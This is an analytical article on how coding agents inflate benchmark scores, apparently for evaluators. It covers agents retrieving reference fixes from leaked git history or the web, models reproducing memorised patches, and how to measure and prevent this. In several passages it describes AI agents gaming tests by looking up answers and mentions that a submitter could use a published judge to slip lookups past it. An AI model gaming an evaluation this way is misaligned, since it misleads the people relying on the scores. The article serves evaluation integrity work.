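**Replacement** repeats only the flagged runs, in a sealed environment, and keeps the other results. This accounts for *h* and takes a moderate amount of compute. Successes from undetected lookups still count, however. The method is also biased in a less obvious way, because agents tend to look for the fix when they are stuck.

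Suppose an agent finds its own fix in half its runs of a task, and in the other half gets stuck and looks up the answer. In a sealed environment it would pass 50% of the time. Replacing only the lookup runs with sealed reruns keeps every pass the agent earned without looking up the answer and gives each stuck run a second attempt, which succeeds half the time. The estimate is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, which is 25 percentage points too high. Repeating all runs of every affected task reduces this bias.

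**A full rerun** repeats every task in a sealed environment. It costs the most but doesn't depend on a judge to find the lookups. Its estimate of the leak-free score is too high if any leakage route remains open, and too low if sealing breaks something the agent legitimately needs.

Some evaluators drop the flagged runs from the count. For Jain's data that gives 236/330, or 72%, which is close to the sealed score, but the two may not be close on other data. The method assumes that the tasks with lookups were as hard as the ones without.

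IQuestLab, the AI division of a Chinese hedge fund, first announced that its open model IQuest-Coder-V1 had scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), the evaluation had used outdated images in which the model could read future commits. IQuestLab reran the full evaluation in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%, a drop of 5.2 points, or 26 of the 500 tasks.

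The model's own paper, *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also gives the lower figure. But its passage on SWE-bench Verified omits the earlier score and the reason it changed, so a reader who has seen both numbers can't tell from it which to trust.

### Comparing the estimates on the same runs

Gupta and colleagues provide enough data to compare rescoring with a full rerun. They gave 13 models five attempts at each SWE-bench Pro task in the public containers, then five more in copies without the future git history. They blocked network access throughout, so the git history was the main place agents could find the fix. They also counted passing runs in which the agent had displayed the exact fix commit.

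The table also includes one of the Qwen models they tested separately and Jain's result for Opus 4.8 Max. The rescored column is the open score minus the reported leakage.

| Model | Open | Rescored | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 52.8% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 49.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 39.6% | 43.4% |
| Opus 4.8 Max (Jain) | 87.1% | 32% | 73.0% |

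For Opus 4.6, rescoring gives a higher score than the rerun, probably because the count missed agents that reached the fix in other ways, such as through a copy on another branch. Gupta and colleagues call their count a lower bound for this reason. For the other four models, rescoring gives a lower score than the rerun, as expected if the agents could have solved some of those tasks themselves. The two errors work in opposite directions, so a rescored result may be too high or too low, and the audit alone isn't enough to tell which.

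The set-up also matters. Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points here but less than 1 point on the same benchmark in Jain's strict harness. The two teams used different harnesses and prompts, and Jain notes that agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when he told them to keep working without stopping. Neither study can explain the difference, so an estimate of inflation applies only to the specific combination of model, harness, prompt and images tested.

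### When the prompt sends agents to the history

Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of prompts by telling four Qwen models to consult git before editing. The models had to read the full change history of every file they wanted to edit and search all branches for every function or variable named in the issue.

| Model | Sealed, normal prompt | Open, normal prompt | Open, told to read history | Estimated leakage when told |
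|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 43.4% | 57.8% | 64.5% | 27.6 points |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 49.7% | 51.4% | 66.8% | 23.1 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.7% | 47.4% | 55.5% | 11.8 points |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 45.2% | 46.7% | 48.9% | 4.0 points |

With the normal prompt, Qwen3.5 27B did no better with open history than with sealed history, and it almost never displayed the fix. When told to read the history, it scored 7.8 points above its sealed result. The open containers exposed the fix under both prompts, but the agent rarely looked for it unless told to. An evaluator who finds no gap between one agent's open and sealed scores therefore can't assume that the images are clean.

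Gupta and colleagues describe the gap between the last score and the sealed score as the effect of leakage, which comes to 17.1 points for Qwen3.6 27B and 21.1 for Qwen3-Coder Next. But those conditions differ in both the history and the prompt. Reading a file's earlier history is ordinary good practice and may have raised scores legitimately. The study did not run the instruction with a sealed history, which would have separated the two effects. Most of the gain probably came from leaked fixes, since the agents displayed them so often.

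### Putting a range on the difference

Agents vary from run to run, so two scores for the same agent will differ even if nothing leaked. A paired comparison measures the difference on each task separately, which stops differences in difficulty between tasks from blurring the result:

1. Run the same tasks in the open and sealed environments with the same model version, harness, prompt and budget. Run the two conditions over the same period, in case the provider changes the model.
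2. Repeat each task several times in both conditions.
3. For each task *i*, compute *d*ᵢ, the share of open runs that passed minus the share of sealed runs that passed.
4. Average the *d*ᵢ over all *N* tasks. With *s* as their standard deviation, an approximate 95% range is the average ± 1.96 *s*/√*N*.

With one run per condition, each *d*ᵢ is 1, 0 or −1. If *b* tasks passed only in the open environment and *c* only in the sealed one, the formula becomes

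(*b* − *c*)/*N* ± 1.96 √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N*.

Jain gives neither *b* nor *c*, but the counts above give *b* − *c* = 103. Only 94 tasks failed in the standard harness, so *c* can't be more than 94. The drop for Opus 4.8 Max was 14.1 points, with a margin of error between ±2.5 points (if *c* was 0) and ±4.5 points (if *c* was 94). Even with the wider margin, chance can't explain the drop.

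IQuest-Coder's correction is less certain. If IQuestLab ran each task once in both evaluations, the same reasoning gives 5.2 points, with a margin of error between 1.9 and 5.7 points. With the largest margin, the range includes zero. The 5.2 points are therefore only a rough estimate of what the leak added, but IQuestLab was still right to withdraw the old score because the environment was faulty.

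Gupta and colleagues report margins of about ±1.6 points for single scores on SWE-bench Pro. The difference between two scores has a margin of about ±2.3 points. Of the 13 models they tested, only Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had scores that changed by more than that after sealing. The two Gemini models scored slightly higher, which the researchers rightly treat as noise.

Those margins treat all 3,655 attempts as independent, but five attempts at the same task aren't, because an agent that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again. The evaluator can account for this by grouping runs by task, as the per-task differences above do. More runs per task reduce random noise, but only more tasks reduce uncertainty about whether the result holds for other bugs. Extra runs therefore help less and less when a leak strongly affects a few tasks and barely affects the rest.

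### When sealing lowers a score for innocent reasons

A sealed environment can also remove resources that an agent would use legitimately. In its own evaluations, CAISI found that agents used the internet most often to install packages. If an agent fails because the sealed image lacks a package, a paired comparison would count that failure as inflation.

Jain's strict harness avoids most of this by leaving the package registries open. But it removes all earlier commits as well as later ones, and it blocks documentation along with the fixes. Gupta and colleagues removed only the future history, so their gaps are a cleaner measure of how much that history raised scores.

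Other faults affect both conditions equally. Gupta and colleagues mention two astropy tasks in SWE-bench Verified that fail even with a correct patch, some tasks from the requests library that fail when outside websites don't respond, and 3 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks that always fail on Amazon's servers. Faults that are always present lower both scores by the same amount, so they don't change the difference between them, but intermittent faults add noise to it.

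An evaluator can check for innocent losses in several ways:

- Read the open runs of tasks that passed only in the open environment. If the agent never retrieved the fix, then luck or a missing resource probably explains the sealed failure.
- Include an agent that rarely looks up fixes. In Jain's study, Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point on both benchmarks, so his harness can't have broken many tasks, unless newer models rely more on documentation from the web.
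- Add some tasks whose fixes have never been public. Sealing should make no difference to these.

Defective tasks, which OpenAI estimates make up about 30% of SWE-bench Pro, also make the drop in score after sealing harder to interpret. If a leaked fix supplied a detail that the tests require but the task statement omits, the drop reflects the defect in the task more than the agent's ability. Reporting the difference separately for tasks that reviewers have judged sound would help.

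### What leaderboards and evaluators should publish

Terminal-Bench has the strictest rules among the leaderboards discussed here. Companies must submit a trajectory for every passing trial of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and a judge model reads all of them. If the agent looked up the solution, for instance on the internet, the trial gets zero reward. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings. The team promised to publish the judge so that companies can check their runs before submitting.

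Zero reward is a form of rescoring, so it underestimates what an agent could have done by itself. It makes more sense as a deterrent than as a measurement. The Terminal-Bench team also has little choice, because its tasks need the internet and can't simply be sealed. But a dishonest submitter could use the published judge to find lookups that it misses.

CAISI recommends sharing trajectories because outsiders can find problems that the evaluator missed. SWE-bench had published the logs of its leaderboard entries, so when people discovered the flaw in its git history, they could check which results it had affected. An evaluator with a private benchmark or commercial secrets can share a representative subset instead, or at least describe the configuration and how reviewers checked the runs. CAISI also advises evaluators to enforce the rules in their prompts, by discarding the runs that break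 them if violations are rare and automatically scoring those runs as failures if violations are common.

CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned of the difference only by reading their transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state which set-up to use. Epoch AI avoids this confusion by stating on its results page that its containers have no network access and no git history from after the original issue.

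*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail. The trail would accompany every score and explain how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the evaluator did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would also include a separate score for that part.

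Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' private benchmarks as well, and names CursorBench as one that outsiders can't check. This is a fair objection to Cursor's preferred solution, because keeping tasks private to make it harder for an agent to find the fix also makes it harder for anyone else to verify the score. He also criticises OpenAI for publishing the overall results of its SWE-bench Pro audit without saying which tasks it had judged broken. Without those labels, other evaluators can't calculate a score on the sound tasks.

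Most of Ganhotra's list concerns the benchmark, which needs such a review only once per version. Each new score also needs its own evidence, because whether an agent looked up the fixes depends on the individual runs. The template below covers both the benchmark and the runs. The right-hand column fills it in for Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, using what Jain published, and shows how much even a fairly detailed study can leave out.

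| Item to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Benchmark, version and number of tasks scored | SWE-bench Pro, 731 public tasks |
| Known defects in the tasks | About 30% broken, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Model, effort setting, harness and prompt | Opus 4.8 at maximum effort in Cursor's harness; prompt not given |
| Date and state of the images | Copied before the repair of the git history |
| Access to history and network | Open in the first run; no old history and only package registries in the second |
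| Runs per task | Not given |
| Open score | 87.1% |
| Sealed score | 73.0% |
| Points gained, with a 95% range | 14.1; range not given |
| Share of successes with a retrieved fix | 63% |
| How the auditor defined and detected retrieval, and its error rates | A model read each full trajectory; error rates not given |
| Tasks that failed for technical reasons | Not given |
| Trajectories and results for each task | Short excerpts only |

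## Testing whether a model has memorised the fix

Sealing an environment controls what an agent can read during a run, but it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. If the training data included a project's later code, release notes or the merged pull request, the model may be able to write the fix without looking anything up. An evaluator can't delete one fix from a commercial model's weights, so the remaining options are to test for memorisation and to use tasks the model can't have seen.

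### What recall looks like in a run

An agent that recalls a fix leaves no suspicious command in its trajectory, and NVIDIA's judges could count remembered code only when the agent mentioned it. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one of its examples, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included statements that Django had perhaps added `edit_only` around version 4.1 or 4.2 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes, so removing every reference patch from the training data would not have removed it.

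Anthropic describes a different pattern in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one run, the model designed, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the developers' patch at the end and reproduced the patch's exact helper functions. The model did its own work for most of that run, so an auditor who read only the early steps would find nothing wrong.

To detect memorisation, Anthropic has a model compare every patch with the reference solution and estimate the probability that the patch was memorised. The auditing model has to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule flags copied comments. If any attempt by any of the compared models looks memorised, Anthropic drops the task for all of them. At Anthropic's reference threshold, this removed 8–15% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. Mythos Preview's lead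 over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement between the two models. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show how much memorisation adds to either model's score. The method detects only recall that produces matching text, and in a task like django-14725 one remembered name can decide the result even if the rest of the patch is original.

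### OpenAI's probe

In February 2026, OpenAI published a more direct test. For every task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 questioned three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-5 received the task's number, description, reference patch and tests.
2. It had 15 turns to draw out details of the task. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's reply, and adapt its approach to earlier answers.
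3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong".
4. For each "strong" case, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much of the answer itself.

People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models reproduced the reference patch or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many "strong" cases it found for each model, so the probe shows that memorisation exists but not how common it is.

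The strongest published evidence of memorisation is Gemini's answer on the Django username bug. Given only the task number, Gemini produced both changed lines and the right file and line numbers. Its version of the issue was less accurate. It suggested the merged pattern instead of the one Grosse had proposed, so it may have learned the fix from Django's own history rather than from a copy of the benchmark.

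In another example, the task was to stop Django from querying the database when a login has no username. GPT-5.2 received part of the task description and produced the right condition, `if username is None or password is None`, although that part didn't mention passwords. OpenAI calls this the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the check in the wrong place. The merged fix first looks for a username under a custom field name. GPT-5.2's version returns before that lookup, so it would reject a login that supplied the username that way.

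Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code that an astropy fix deletes. This shows that the model remembered the old file, which contained those lines. It is weak evidence that the model remembered the fix, because the model already knew from the question that the fix stopped the conversion those lines perform.

The probe also measures what a questioner who has the answer can extract by persistent questioning, which may differ from what an agent recalls during an ordinary run. Running the same probe on tasks newer than the models would show how often models can get a "strong" rating from hints and ordinary programming skill alone.

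### OpenAI's two benchmark decisions

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of this evidence and the faulty tests it had found, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model produced a complete reference patch word for word. Length may explain part of the difference, since SWE-bench Pro's fixes average about 107 lines and are much harder to reproduce in full.

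In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The faults were tests that were too strict or checked too little, and prompts that left out requirements or were misleading.

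These task faults aren't leaks, since a model that had never seen the fixes would face them too, but they make leaks harder to detect. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but the engineers considered only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 passes came from tasks they considered broken. Tests that check too little were the main fault in about 69 tasks, so in at least 36 cases an agent passed despite strict tests or a missing or misleading requirement. The agent may have guessed well or followed the project's conventions, but it may also have looked up or remembered the fix.

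### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

Other researchers test for memorisation by withholding information that a solver would normally need. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic an issue and the project's name, but no code or list of files. Each model had to name one file that needed changing, and its answer counted as correct if the reference patch edited that file.

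The best model, o3, named the correct file for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Some issues mention the file, so Liang and colleagues also calculated accuracy excluding issues that contain a file path or import statement. The table shows their results averaged over the ten models.

| Tasks | Number | Accuracy, all issues | Accuracy, no path or import in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
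| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same 12 projects | 217 | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Issues from seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 50.4% | 37.4% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised individual tasks and are also biased towards SWE-bench's 12 projects. The averages support memorisation better than project bias. On newer issues, the models did about as well in other popular projects as in SWE-bench's own, but they did much better on the original benchmark tasks than on all the others.

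In a second test, they removed the functions that the fix changes and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also occurred in the developers' code. For Claude 4 Opus, this overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the other projects. In a third test, they showed models the code just before a change and asked them to continue it. In 11.7% to 31.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, depending on the model, at least one continuation matched the fix exactly. These results are harder to interpret because there was no comparison set and many fixes are short enough to guess.

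*E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs, measures the share of 12-token sequences in the agent's code that also occur in the original. Sequences of this length are less likely to match by chance than shorter ones. The strongest signs of memorisation were in Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, so the problem isn't limited to older models.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran the file-naming test on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They compared SWE-bench Verified with 500 issues from BeetleBox, a bug-finding dataset, and with two sets from *SWE-rebench* (2025), which continually collects new tasks from GitHub. They also repeated the test with a list of the project's files. These are the results for Claude 3.7:

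| Tasks | At least one file, issue only | All files, issue only | At least one file, with file list | All files, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.0% | 63.2% | 82.4% | 73.0% |
| BeetleBox | 44.6% | 12.0% | 59.8% | 17.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 38.5% | 19.3% | 81.7% | 44.0% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 30.0% | 8.0% | 70.0% | 22.0% |

The study emphasises that the models named every changed file at least five times as often on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. But that measure favours SWE-bench Verified, where most fixes touch only one file, so naming one file is the same as naming them all. The rate of finding at least one changed file is a fairer comparison, and it was only about 1.6 times as high on SWE-bench Verified.

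### Familiar code, easier issues or a remembered fix

Someone who knows the project could pass the test without prior exposure to the tasks, although Prathifkumar and colleagues describe this as logically impossible. A Django developer who read the title of the username bug would probably look in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py` without having seen the fix. A model trained on Django's code could make the same connection.

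The file lists help separate these explanations. With the list, Claude 3.7 found at least one file in the January 2025 tasks about as often as in SWE-bench Verified, even though the January issues were newer than its training data. Much of its disadvantage on those tasks apparently came from not knowing the file names. Scores on the September tasks and BeetleBox were still lower, perhaps because the issues were harder or the models had memorised parts of SWE-bench.

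Differences in difficulty complicate any comparison between benchmarks. People selected the issues in SWE-bench Verified for clear wording, which makes the faulty file easier to find. Liang and colleagues compared the number of files and issue length for some of their task sets, but issues of equal length can differ greatly in how much they reveal.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the same tasks. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it does. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation layer converted the names in the agent's commands back to the real ones, and the project's own tests checked that the rewritten code behaved as before and still had the bug.

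Disguising the tasks lowered Pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 points for four models. In the three models tested on each change separately, renaming lowered the score most, and rewording the issue had little effect. Chen and colleagues analysed the extra actions of two models and found that more than 80% were spent finding and reading code.

The drop could simply mean that odd names make code harder to understand. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which suggests that familiarity explains the drop on the older tasks. But a test this small could easily miss a drop like the one on SWE-bench Verified, where the disguise reduced this model's successes by about a quarter. Here, that would be only four or five tasks.

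The disguise also can't show whether a model knows Django well or remembers a particular fix, because new names interfere with both. Chen and colleagues tested for specific memories separately. People revealed each issue piece by piece and checked whether a model supplied details it hadn't been given. Every model recalled something in more than 65% of tasks, but this includes naming an affected file or function. The models recalled the patch or tests themselves in more than 18% of tasks.

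I think these tests together show that some memorisation of SWE-bench fixes is very likely, but none reliably estimates how many points it adds. Familiarity with a project such as Django is a legitimate advantage if the score is meant to predict how well an agent will work on that project. It inflates the score only if readers use the score to predict performance on code the model has never seen.

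### Whether the fix was there to learn

An availability audit searches for copies of the fix in places where developers collect training data. *AgentSeal* did this for all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks. For 234 tasks (32%), it found text from the reference patch in repositories other than the original, and for 148 (20.2%), it found hidden test code in the public pull request. For 12 tasks, it found a direct match in an index of code that may serve as training data.

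None of this shows that a model learned the fix. The audit couldn't date the 234 copies, so some may be newer than the models, and people may have made others to run the benchmark. *AgentSeal* therefore treats them as cases to investigate and doesn't claim a 32% contamination rate.

The audit weakens one common defence, which is to build benchmarks from projects under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes modified versions to share the code. *SWE Atlas* uses these projects because companies are less likely to train on them. But people copy such code into other repositories, so a company that avoids the original may still collect a copy.

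Better evidence is available when a developer publishes the training data. Prathifkumar and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues that found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the data used to train StarCoder, an open code model. Builders can compare their own training and test tasks in a similar way, but outsiders can't do this for most commercial models.

Even finding a benchmark's answers in the training data doesn't prove that a model's score is inflated. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, in its own training data. It then altered 100 of the questions to give them different answers. All three models it tested scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, so memorised answers probably contributed little to their scores.

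### Tasks the model cannot have seen

The simplest protection is to use tasks newer than the model, drawn from a growing collection such as *SWE-rebench*. This protection is temporary because the next model may train on the same fixes. Scores from different months also come from different tasks, so evaluators have to run all the models on the same recent set to compare them fairly.

Builders can also write new tasks whose fixes have never been public. According to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), DeepSWE has 113 such tasks in 91 open-source projects, and its builders never merged the reference solutions into those projects. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 100 tasks, mostly for public projects they knew well. The engineers couldn't use bugs already fixed in public, and had to write the reference solutions without AI help.

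Vrdoljak and colleagues compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets, using commits, task names and similarity of text and code. A model reviewed the closest pairs and found no duplicates. The team also watches the original projects in case developers later make the same change. These checks protect against memory of the fix, but the tested models may still know the surrounding code.

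A third protection is to keep tasks private. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* releases 24 tasks and holds back 76 because its builders expect the public ones to enter training data eventually. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) publishes 50 tasks and keeps 50 private, but takes all of them from real pull requests. If those pull requests are public, holding back a task hides its inclusion in the benchmark but leaves its fix available for training.

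A held-out set can reveal memorisation if a model's score rises faster on the public tasks than on the private ones. However, small sets can reveal only large differences. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* scores have margins of error of 3.3 to 5.5 points over the full set of 100 tasks. If results vary similarly between tasks in both subsets, the gap between scores on the 24 public and 76 private tasks would have a margin of about 8 to 13 points. Tracking this gap over several models would help more than a single comparison, because the difference in difficulty between the two subsets should stay roughly the same.

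Private tasks also become less private with use. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the task and code to its developer's servers, so the evaluator has to trust the developer not to train on them.

For material that must be public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of text that the builder puts in every benchmark file so that developers can search their training data for it and exclude any file that contains it. This works only if developers run the search and people who copy the files keep the string. A canary string also can't protect a fix taken from a public project such as Django, because the project's own source code doesn't contain the string.

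### Publishing trajectories without publishing answers

Outsiders need trajectories to check whether an agent looked up the fix, but every successful trajectory contains a working fix. Publishing them adds little risk for SWE-bench tasks, since the developers' fixes are already public, but the first successful trajectory published for a newly written task may also be the first public copy of an answer. Publishing the environment can also expose the answer. The *ExpertCrowd-SWE* images contain the reference solution in a folder that the agent can't read, but anyone who downloads an image and controls the machine can open that folder.

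CAISI suggests sharing solutions only on request or making them harder to collect automatically. It also suggests publishing only a subset of the trajectories, but outsiders then can't check the runs behind the rest of the score. Maintainers of a benchmark with private tasks could let an independent auditor read all the trajectories under a confidentiality agreement, publish the auditor's findings with each score, and release the full record when they retire the tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues already plan to retire their public tasks periodically. Retiring private tasks on the same schedule would eventually let everyone check the old scores without exposing answers that evaluators still need.
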